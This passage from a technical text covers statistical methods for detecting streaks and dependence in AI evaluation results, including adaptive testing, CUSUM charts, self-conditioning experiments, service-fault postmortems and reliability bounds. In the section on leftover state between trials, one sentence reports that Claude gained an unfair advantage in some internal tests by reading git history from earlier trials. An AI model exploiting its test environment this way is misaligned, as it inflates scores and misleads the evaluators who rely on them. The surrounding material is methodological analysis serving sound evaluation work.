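P(choosing this task, given earlier results) × P(this outcome, given the task and the ability θ).

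If the program chose the task using only the recorded results, the first factor doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect which ability makes the record most probable. The analyst therefore gets the same estimate as if someone had fixed the same list of tasks in advance.

Chang and Ying proved that, under the one-parameter model, the estimate converges to the true ability even when the task bank is limited. If the bank has tasks of every difficulty, the standard error approaches 2/√n after n tasks, which is the smallest possible value. A limited bank makes it larger. When tasks also differ in discrimination, the proof requires discrimination to have upper and lower limits. They construct a case in which discrimination grows without limit. After an unlucky start, each later outcome moves the estimate so little that it can stay too low forever, even if the system passes every remaining task.

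The runs test needs the probabilities of all the other records that could have occurred, and those depend on the selection rule. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three questions. Everyone starts with question A. Those who fail it get the easier question B, and those who pass it get the harder question C. Someone who fails A and passes B has the record fail, pass. Shuffling this record might produce a pass on A and a fail on B, which can't happen because nobody who passes A sees B.

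Shuffling within difficulty bands, which helped with the 60-task log, doesn't solve the problem. In a staircase, difficulty rises after a pass and falls after a failure, so the list of difficulties determines every outcome except the last. Holding that list fixed leaves no outcomes to shuffle.

In *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, Mislevy and Chang (1998) discuss why the usual definition of independent responses, which is written for fixed tests, seems to give the wrong probabilities for adaptive ones. The contradiction goes away once the model includes how the program selects the questions.

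The condition about recorded results is easy to break. Suppose a system passes half its tasks, and a tester watching it work replaces the task in half of the attempts that are heading for failure, without logging the attempt. Out of every 100 attempts, the log then contains 50 passes and 25 failures. The logged pass rate is 67%, and the ability estimate is about 0.7 logits too high, an error that no later analysis of the log can correct.

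The estimate also assumes that the task difficulties are correct and that the system does not change during the test. If outcomes depend on one another, the reported standard error will often be too small.

### Simulating the whole procedure

To test an adaptive record for clustering, an analyst has to compare it with what a steady system would have produced *in the same adaptive test*. This requires a program that can run the test on a simulated system:

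1. Estimate the real system's ability from its record.
2. Give a simulated system that ability, and let it start where the real one started.
3. Draw a pass or failure at random with the probability that the item response model gives for this task.
4. Let the original selection rule choose the next task from the simulated results, and apply the original stopping rule.
5. Estimate the ability again from the simulated record and calculate the statistic, such as the number of runs.
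6. Repeat this 9,999 times and see how unusual the real record is.

The simulation described earlier for fixed tests kept the tasks in their original order. Here, the simulation has to select each system's next task from the bank using that system's earlier simulated results.

Suppose a staircase record of 200 tasks has 100 passes and 100 runs. That many runs is typical under the ordinary runs test. But simulated steady systems average 121 runs in the staircase, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so 100 runs is more than three standard deviations below average. Fewer than one steady system in a thousand would have so few runs, so the record is strong evidence of clustering.

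The average product of neighbouring residuals works here too. Once the program has chosen a task, a steady system's chance of passing it depends only on the task's difficulty, so the residual averages zero regardless of earlier results. The system that benefits from success passes half of its tasks after either outcome, but the difficulties predict 40% after a pass and 60% after a failure. Its residuals therefore average above zero after a pass and below zero after a failure, a dependence that doesn't appear in the raw outcomes. The analyst still needs the simulation to get a p-value, because residuals calculated from an estimated ability are slightly related to one another even for a steady system.

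Some residual checks need to be adjusted for adaptive tests. One such check counts how many test takers pass both questions in a pair and compares this with the expected number. Van Rijn and colleagues found that it gives wrong results for adaptive tests unless the expected numbers account for the routing.

### Cumulative sums of residuals

A simulation of the number of runs gives one p-value for the whole record, so it doesn't show when the system did unusually well or badly. Educational testing uses the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to find such periods. It borrowed the method from factories, which use it to detect when a production process drifts.

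Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, describe a version for adaptive tests. Write rₖ for the residual on the k-th task and N for the number of tasks. Two sums start at zero and change after every task:

C⁺ₖ = max(0, C⁺ₖ₋₁ + rₖ/N)

C⁻ₖ = min(0, C⁻ₖ₋₁ + rₖ/N)

C⁺ grows when the system does better than expected for a while, and returns to zero when worse results have offset the surplus. C⁻ does the same for poor results. Multiplying either sum by N converts it to a number of passes above or below expectation, which is easier to read. For example, five straight passes on tasks with a 50% success probability add 2.5 passes to C⁺ multiplied by N.

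The analyst raises an alarm if C⁺ goes above an upper threshold or C⁻ below a lower one. The ready-made thresholds often used in factories assume normally distributed measurements, so they don't fit single passes and failures. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer simulated adaptive tests with 1,000 steady test takers at a time and recorded the highest C⁺ and lowest C⁻ each reached. They set the upper threshold so that 2.5% of the steady test takers went above it, and the lower one so that 2.5% went below it. A steady test taker then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. Because the thresholds are based on the most extreme values in the whole test, the analyst can check the chart after every task without increasing that chance.

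That study used questions with several possible scores. The same researchers had already tried the method on adaptive tests in *The use of statistical process control charts for person fit analysis* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 1998), and they developed it further in *CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001). They did this because the older checks for unusual answer patterns don't keep their known error rates when the test is adaptive. In *Outlier detection in high-stakes certification testing*, Meijer applied such control charts to the records of 1,392 real candidates.

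Wan and Keller (2023), in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, give an example with 40 pass/fail questions. They simulated 10,000 test takers, repeated the simulation 100 times, and obtained thresholds of ±0.114, or about 4.6 passes above or below expectation. An ordinary test taker in their example was never more than 2.8 passes above expectation. An adaptive test can't reuse these thresholds because they come from a fixed list of questions. When every task has close to a 50% chance of a pass, the sums move further from expectation by chance, so the thresholds have to be wider.

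The residuals can be calculated from either of two ability estimates. One is the current estimate at each point in the test, which lets evaluators watch the chart while the test is running. This estimate is unreliable early on. It also changes with the system's ability, so if a faulty update makes the system worse halfway through, the estimate falls too, and later failures soon stop looking surprising.

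The final estimate avoids this but is available only at the end. In the one-parameter model, the residuals add up to exactly zero at the most probable ability, so a stretch of unusually good results always comes with unusually poor ones elsewhere in the record. The chart can show that the first half was better than the second, but not which half was normal.

An alarm often comes some time after the change that caused it. To find when the change began, Wan and Keller relay the advice to look for the last point where the sum was near zero before it crossed the threshold. Neither the chart nor the runs test can show what caused the change.

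### Stopping after a streak

Some testers keep going until the system has passed several tasks in a row. A system that passes each task with probability p, independently of the others, needs on average

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

tasks to reach k passes in a row. For p = 0.5 and k = 5, this is 62.

| Success probability | Average number of tasks until five straight passes | Chance of five straight passes within 100 tasks |
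|---|---|---|
| 30% | 586 | 15% |
| 50% | 62 | 81% |
| 70% | 16 | over 99% |
| 90% | 7 | over 99% |

Almost any system can therefore meet the rule "test until five straight passes" if the tester is patient. Good and poor systems differ only in how long they take to meet it, and a certificate that covers only the last five tasks omits that information.

The full record is still useful, because the decision to stop depended only on recorded results. On average, the 50% system passes 31 of its 62 tasks, so anyone who sees all the results will not mistake it for a 90% system. Short records can still be misleading, because about 3% of the time the 50% system passes its first five tasks and stops with a perfect record.

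A better rule counts every failure. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system passes 90% of tasks or only 50%. The evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after each pass and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after each failure, and certifies the system if the score reaches 20. This is a simple case of the tests described earlier that stay valid however often someone checks. Six straight passes at the start are enough, but each failure cancels nearly three passes. A 50% system has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, while a 90% system gets there after about nine tasks on average.

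Adaptive tests of AI models usually stop at a chosen standard error instead of after a streak. This is much less of a problem because the standard error depends mainly on which tasks the model attempted. Some stopping rules also depend on other models. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026), a model stops receiving tasks once its rank relative to its neighbours is sufficiently certain, so a model with close rivals gets a longer test than an equally good one without them. Simulating such a test for one model therefore requires simulating its rivals too. The method used 2% of the full set of tasks.

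### Adaptive tests of language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to models still in training. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. They then tested six models at 61 to 94 points during training, using 10 to 500 questions per benchmark. The adaptive test selected very easy questions early in training and harder ones as a model improved.

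With ten questions per benchmark chosen by the test, the total up-and-down movement in measured ability between training points was about 11 times the net gain. For accuracy on ten random questions, the total movement was 29 times the net gain. Scoring random questions with the item response model reduced this to 18 times, so both the scoring and the choice of questions helped. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no upward trend, but its measured ability kept rising.

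When Hofmann and colleagues let the program stop once it reached a given precision, it needed about 20 questions at the start of one model's training and more than 80 midway through. They also point out that questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model will soon receive mainly those questions, and a streak among them could come from differences in difficulty that the item response model doesn't measure.

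Li, Tang and colleagues present ATLAS, an adaptive test meant for finished models, in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks, setting aside 10% of the models for testing. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of zero and asks the question closest to it in difficulty. It then picks each question at random from the five most informative ones and updates the estimate. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen value, but asks at least 30 questions and at most 500.

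On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions out of 5,600 to reach a standard error of 0.1. Its estimates differed from those based on all the questions by 0.157 on average, a clear improvement on the 0.240 for 100 random questions. But the stated standard error looks too low. If it were correct, the average difference should be about 0.08. The differences were about twice that on HellaSwag and on another benchmark, WinoGrande, though not on TruthfulQA, where the average was 0.064. This may be because the program tends to select questions whose discrimination happens to be overestimated, and so treats them as more informative than they are. An analyst who simulates an adaptive test with these overestimated values will also get the wrong thresholds.

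Difficulty ratings also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues estimated the ratings from models released before May 2024 and used them to test later models, the average error on the ARC benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

The order of passes and failures in ATLAS gives no information about streaks in the models themselves, because the program looked up existing answers in an order set by its selection rule. Any clustering or alternation beyond chance must come from that rule or from errors in the difficulty ratings.

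Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on medical knowledge in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The questions came from a bank of 2,815 unpublished questions from a Chinese national examination, with difficulties based on the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. In simulations, the adaptive test needed an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of about 0.32, while random selection needed 89. The real models needed an average of 37 questions.

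In this study, the bank also ran out of hard questions for the six strongest models, which passed 85% to 90% of their adaptive questions instead of about half. Their estimated abilities are above 2, but the hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44 and most are close to 0. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23, because a question that a model passes 90% of the time provides little information. At that pass rate, runs of passes average ten questions, so a long streak by o1 would reflect the bank's lack of hard questions as much as the model's ability. Bergstrom (1990), in a note in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, suggests averaging the gap between ability and difficulty over the test and working out the pass rate that this gap implies. If that rate is far from 50%, the bank didn't have suitable tasks. If it is close to 50% but the system's actual pass rate isn't, the system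 behaved inconsistently.

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the adaptive estimates and those from the full bank, and the same ranking of all 38 models. The identical ranking is hard to believe. Neighbouring models differ by only 0.08 on average in the full-bank results, about a quarter of the standard error, so the adaptive test should have swapped many of them. One small Qwen model passed 62.5% of its adaptive questions and another passed 43%, yet the first has the lower estimate. The first model would have needed much easier questions, and the bank has few of those. The published estimates may have been sorted separately from the models they belong to, which would also make the correlation too high. Such an error would not affect the reported reduction in the number of questions.

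*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and warns that adaptive selection gives models different sequences of tasks, which makes the models harder to compare directly and the results harder to reproduce. The selected tasks may also not represent the whole benchmark, so the pass rate on them can't be used as the pass rate for the whole benchmark.

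Adaptive tests give different systems different tasks, which also makes it harder to check a streak against other systems' results on the same tasks. In ATLAS, the questions for any two models overlapped by only 11% to 23%, or four to nine out of 40. An evaluator who finds a suspicious streak in an adaptive test will usually have to run other systems on those tasks afterwards.

Ling and colleagues also call for complete logs of test paths. To repeat the simulation described above, an analyst needs the selection and stopping rules, the task bank with its difficulty ratings at the time, any random choices and all abandoned tests. If the log contains only tasks and outcomes, the analyst can still estimate ability, as long as the selection used nothing else. But without the selection rule, the analyst can't work out how many runs a steady system would have produced.

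## Finding dependence that comes from the AI system

If passes and failures still cluster after the analyst has allowed for task difficulty and the rule that selected the tasks, the cause is probably in the AI system or the computers that run it. Finding the cause usually takes an experiment, because a list of passes and failures is not enough to tell whether the system is reacting to its own results or drifting.

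### How one result can affect the next

In a shared session, a language model reads the earlier conversation before answering each task, so a wrong answer to one task becomes part of the input for the next. Earlier work can also help with later tasks, for instance if the model has already found out how a tool works.

The conversation also gets longer, which can affect performance regardless of earlier results. When a session nearly reaches the limit of how much text OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports for the Codex team that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. An evaluator who puts 50 tasks into one session could therefore see more failures towards the end even if no task influenced another.

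Some agents keep memory between conversations by saving notes in a file or database and adding them to later prompts. A wrong note can therefore cause errors on tasks in conversations that look separate.

The working environment can also carry effects from one task to the next. An agent that fills the disk or breaks an installed program can make every later task on that machine fail. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make separate trials fail together. In some internal tests, Claude also gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of code changes, from previous trials. A streak of passes in such a test could begin when an earlier trial leaves something useful behind.

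### Service faults and changes of model

A service fault or a new model version can affect a whole stretch of results without any result causing another. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 show that such faults happen and are hard to notice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. On August 5, the company's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third interfered with how the model chose the next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

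The misrouting matters most for streaks because the routing was "sticky". Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An affected user could get a run of poor answers while other users noticed nothing. That user's failures would cluster within the session, just as they would if the model's errors were causing further errors.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have made the problem hard to detect. Suppose a system normally passes 70% of tasks but only 50% on the wrong server. If 16% of requests go there, the overall pass rate falls by 3.2 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 2,600 attempts before the fault and another 2,600 during it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop with a 5% false-alarm rate. If 0.8% of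 requests go there, the evaluator would need about a million attempts in each period.

The software around a model can change as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, the agent used less reasoning by default.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software deleted the model's older reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.
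- From April 16 to 20, an instruction to write less contributed to worse coding. In later tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. An evaluation that ran without a break would never have triggered the idle-session bug, but one that the evaluator paused for lunch could have produced worse results after the pause.

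OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints by running the same evaluations on each type of hardware and many versions of the program. Tibo reports that the team found no single large cause. The team removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. A bug in how the model selected words affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

A provider can also replace a model without changing the name evaluators use to request it. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, requests for the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had started going to the general gemini-2.5-pro. An evaluator who kept requesting the 05-06 version would have recorded results from two models under one name.

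Some effects of the computing setup don't produce streaks. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with six resource settings on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line. Between the strictest setting and no limit, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. But a constant memory limit mostly hurts tasks that need a lot of memory, wherever they are in the order. It therefore acts like task difficulty and would cause streaks only if those tasks were next to each other. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

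Conditions that change over time are a more likely cause of streaks. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy. They did not measure this effect, so it can't yet explain any particular streak, but it is a reason to check the timestamps in a log. They advise running evaluations at several times and on several days.

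### An experiment that separates the causes

To find out what causes the dependence, an evaluator can repeat the same tasks in new random orders under three conditions. In the first, a program resets the conversation, memory and working environment before each task. In the second, it resets only the conversation. In the third, it resets nothing until the system has attempted the whole set. The evaluator alternates the conditions over the same days so that a service fault is likely to affect all three.

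Alongside these, the evaluator runs *reference tasks*, a small fixed set that the system attempts at regular intervals, with everything reset before each task. Their difficulty never changes and the system cannot access earlier results, so a change in their pass rate that is too large to be chance must come from the model or the service.

For results on the same task, the explanations predict different patterns:

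| Explanation | Everything reset | Only the conversation reset | Nothing reset | Reference tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No dependence; tasks from the streak do no better than before or after it | Same | Same | Steady |
| Easier tasks | No dependence; tasks from the streak do well in any position | Same | Same | Steady |
| Earlier results in the conversation | No dependence | No dependence | A task's pass rate depends on the results before it | Steady |
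| Length of the conversation | No dependence | No dependence | A task's pass rate changes with its position, whatever the earlier results | Steady |
| Stored memory or leftover files | No dependence | A task's pass rate depends on what earlier tasks left behind | Same | Steady |
| Service fault | Worse for a limited period | Worse in the same period | Worse in the same period | Worse in the same period |
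| Model update | A lasting change from one date | Same | Same | A lasting change from the same date |

Dependence may have several causes at once. If it appears when only the conversation is reset and is stronger when nothing is reset, both the conversation and the memory or files probably contribute.

With 50 tasks and 40 rounds, each condition has 2,000 attempts. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, that is enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points between the pass rate after a pass and the pass rate after a failure, if most tasks have intermediate success probabilities. Comparing the average pass rates of shared and fresh sessions is also useful, but it can't replace the test for dependence. If some shared sessions go well and others badly, their average may equal that of the fresh sessions even though the results cluster.

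The choice of reference tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to detect. Anthropic recommends continuously running tasks that an agent nearly always passes, so that any drop in the score is a warning. This works well for detecting outright breakage but less well for a slight loss of ability, because losing half a logit lowers a 98% pass rate only to 96.7%, whereas it lowers a 50% pass rate to 38%. Using both tasks that the agent nearly always passes and tasks that it passes about half the time covers both cases.

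The size of the reference set limits how short a fault can be and still be detected. If the system attempts 20 reference tasks an hour, each with a 70% success probability, the standard error of the hourly pass rate is about 10 percentage points. A fault that lowers the rate to 50% for one hour is then only two standard errors from normal, and evaluators who check every hour will often see such dips by chance. If the fault lasts three hours, the pass rate over the whole period is 3.4 standard errors below normal.

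Sticky routing can make this design misleading, because it may keep the tested session on a faulty server while the reference tasks, which start new sessions, reach healthy ones. The failures then cluster only in the tested session and look like an effect of the conversation. To check, the evaluator can save the conversation up to the point where the failures began and continue it several times in new sessions. If the results are now normal, the server is a more likely cause than the text. If the failures return, something in the conversation is probably responsible, though it may be its length rather than the mistakes in it.

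### Self-conditioning in a running sum

An experimenter can isolate the effect of earlier mistakes by deliberately putting mistakes into the conversation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

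The first test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance wouldn't have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation continued, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the failures.

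One early slip makes nearly all later totals wrong, so marking each total as right or wrong would produce a long streak of failures. Sinha and colleagues scored whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline in accuracy per turn is therefore not just one mistake counted many times.

The drop in accuracy could still have two causes. Models may do worse with longer texts whatever the texts contain, or they may make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate these, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the conversations had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

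With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Length affected larger models less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

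This is strong evidence that earlier errors caused later ones in these models, because the experimenters chose the earlier errors, so drift or a hard stretch of tasks could not have produced them. Corrections scored as failures probably don't explain much of the effect. A model that noticed a wrong total and corrected it would count as failing, since the change from the previous total would be wrong. But a correction at turn 100 would require adding a hundred numbers at once, and without written reasoning even the large models could not reliably add more than about six.

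The effect was absent in the Qwen3 thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The training may reward success on the task over continuing the pattern in the text, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the models to treat each turn more independently. They found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. Ordinary models that reasoned step by step still did worse as errors accumulated, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the effect.

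Other remedies worked less well or are harder to interpret. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checks took up space and contained errors. Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns improved its performance, but this also shortened the text, so we can't attribute the improvement to removing errors alone. Dropping older turns is also possible only because the running sum requires nothing older than the last total.

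The contribution of self-conditioning to streaks in ordinary evaluations is much less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates depend on subjective judgements and cover only failed attempts. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the task. Evaluators have less reason to suspect self-conditioning in a thinking model, but the direct evidence for this comes from one model family and one artificial task.

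### Which part of the task goes wrong

A later experiment shows why a decline during a session needs to be checked for changing difficulty, like any other streak. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write the next number of a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the conversation. Each condition had up to 20 runs with different records.

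In 8,000 steps without added text, the counter never went wrong. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting only the first such error in each run. But the second half was also harder. Some codes recurred after 150 or 300 steps, which could happen only late in the ledger. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so there was no sign of a decline at those distances. The rest of the increase came from false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. In the second half, the model had many more old codes to confuse with new ones.

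Something besides self-conditioning probably contributed to this increase. When Serval counted only steps where the model had made no earlier error of any kind, duplicate errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, with a similar rise on a second computer. Five errors are too few for a firm conclusion, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

Adding irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs on each of two computers, compared with none without the text. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers changed little. A program that adds stored notes or search results to every message might similarly disturb an agent, even if the notes contain no errors.

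One error in the counter can also produce a streak of failures. In another test, Serval increased the counter in one of the model's past answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A model that keeps adding one to a wrong number does each new step correctly, but this scoring marks every line wrong because the counter doesn't match the true count. An evaluator should score each step relative to the state before it, as Sinha and colleagues did, as well as scoring the final result.

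A last test combined the two changes over 200 steps. With irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in no runs when an exact reminder of the count followed the irrelevant text, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 kept the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again.

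These results come from one small model and one artificial task in French. Serval also ran the ledger with other sizes of Qwen3, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions made fewer errors recognising duplicates than the 8-billion one. But all the models belong to one family, and Serval warns against applying the result for a simple counter to other kinds of running total. Sinha and colleagues' models lost track of a running sum without any added text.

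### A hidden Markov study of Claude and GPT

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looked for dependence in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered reasoning questions in one long conversation and programming tasks in another. The reasoning questions came from two reading tests, and the models answered all the BoolQ questions before the RACE-H questions.

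The paper analyses the results with a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the AI system is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success probabilities, and moves between them at random. If the system tends to stay in the same state for many tasks, successes and failures cluster. With only one state, the outcomes are independent apart from differences between the collections of tasks.

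For Claude's reasoning results, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose a model with three states. This model gave a much wider 95% interval for the probability of success on the next task than a model that assumes independence. They conclude that ignoring dependence can make reliability estimates overconfident. This is true whenever there is real dependence, but the study gives only weak evidence of dependence in these records.

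To choose the number of states, they fitted each version to the first 70% of a record and calculated how much probability it gave to the outcomes in the remaining 30%. The score is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a higher (less negative) score is better:

| Record | One state | Three states | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | −72.22 | Three states, by 0.21 |
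| Claude, programming | −21.54 | −23.05 | One state, by 1.51 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −70.38 | One state, by 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | −25.63 | −25.36 | Three states, by 0.27 |
| All four | −189.80 | −191.00 | One state, by 1.20 |

A difference of 0.21 means that the three-state version gave Claude's later reasoning results only about 1.2 times the probability that the one-state version did, whereas the running test of exchangeability described earlier requires a ratio of 20. Across all four records, the one-state version gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 3.3.

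The wider interval can't make up for this, because a three-state model gives wide intervals even when there is no dependence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues showed this themselves with simulated data, and they also refitted the model to Claude's reasoning outcomes in different orders:

| Data | Interval width, assuming independence | Interval width, three states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, dependent | 0.024 | 0.162 |
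| Simulated, independent | 0.026 | 0.146 |
| Claude's reasoning results, original order | not given | 0.218 |
| The same results, fully shuffled | not given | 0.228 |
| The same results, shuffled in blocks | not given | 0.205 |

On simulated independent outcomes, the three-state interval was nearly six times as wide as the one that assumed independence. Real dependence widened it by only another 11%. Shuffling Claude's outcomes, which should have removed any dependence between neighbouring results, made the interval slightly wider. Most of its width must therefore come from something other than the order of the outcomes.

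The model's structure is the likely source. With one state, the analyst estimates only the success rate for each collection of tasks, and a long record makes that estimate quite precise. With three states, the chance of passing the next task also depends on the system's unobservable state and on success rates that may be estimated from few tasks. The three-state model adds this uncertainty even if the states do not exist.

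The estimated states also fit the record poorly. Claude passed 95% of tasks in one state, 66% in another and 16% in the third, which lasted about 16 tasks at a time. Based on the published probabilities of moving between states, Claude would spend half its time in the two weaker states and pass about 69% of tasks in the long run. Yet the same model gives Claude an 89% chance of passing the next task, even in the shuffled record, where the end of the sequence should be no different from the rest. The estimates for the weaker states are probably unreliable.

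The prediction scores are a better test of dependence than the interval width. The three-state model scored 20.9 better than the independent model on the simulated dependent data and 0.3 worse on the simulated independent data, so the scores can detect strong dependence. Total scores in the simulation were about ten times as large as those for Claude's reasoning results, which suggests that the simulated test record was much longer. Dependence of the same strength should therefore have produced a difference of about 2 in Claude's results, but the observed difference was 0.21. Weaker dependence is still possible, and the analyst could test for it by shuffling the outcomes many times within each collection of questions, refitting both models each time, and checking how often the difference in scores is at least 0.21.

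Even a large difference would not have shown that the conversation caused the dependence. Each model attempted each set of tasks in a single conversation, and the order of harder and easier questions within a set could also have created apparent states.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that the results are not direct evidence of how accumulated context affects real use. Real conversations may switch between subjects, and users may change what they ask after seeing a failure. They also warn that using three states does not show that three is the true number, and that the states are statistical constructs, not conditions inside the language model. To attribute the dependence to the conversation, they would need to give the same models the same questions in fresh sessions and in several random orders.

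## Turning a run of successes into a reliability claim

Once an analyst has some idea of whether one result affects the next, they can use a run of successes to make a claim about the system's *reliability*. Reliability is the probability that the system succeeds on a stated number of tasks drawn from a stated *operational profile*, which is the distribution of tasks it will meet in use. Much of the theory comes from engineers who had to decide whether to trust nuclear reactor shutdown software, which rarely fails in tests.

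### The bound for a record without failures

Suppose a system passes all n tasks in a test. If its success probability is p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of this record is pⁿ. The analyst picks a confidence level C, such as 95%, and rules out every p that would give a perfect record a probability below 1 − C. The lowest p that remains satisfies pⁿ = 1 − C, so with confidence C

p ≥ (1 − C)^(1/n).

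At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Passes, with no failures | Success probability is at least | Chance of 20 more passes at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | under 1% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 36% |
| 299 | 99% | 82% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 98% |

After n straight passes, the failure probability is at most approximately 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fifty-nine straight passes therefore don't rule out a failure rate of about 5%, and a system with that rate has a nearly two-in-three chance of failing at least once in its next 20 tasks.

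The 95% confidence means that a system with a success probability below 95% would pass all 59 tasks less than 5% of the time. To say how likely *this* system is to succeed, the analyst also needs a prior, a judgement of how plausible each success probability was before the test. Littlewood and Wright prefer this Bayesian approach in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) because users care more about future failures than about a bound on p. If every success probability was equally plausible beforehand, a system that has passed n tasks will pass the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 59 passes, this is 75% for the next 20 tasks and about 50% for the next 59. The 75% is higher than the 36% in the table because it averages over all the success probabilities that could have produced the record, while the table uses the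 lowest one that the test did not rule out.

The bound requires that the tester fixed n in advance, that the outcomes are independent and that the tasks come from the operational profile. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has similar conditions, and that the standard also requires a way of detecting every failure. If an AI evaluation's grader misses half of all failures, 59 recorded passes support a success probability of only 90%.

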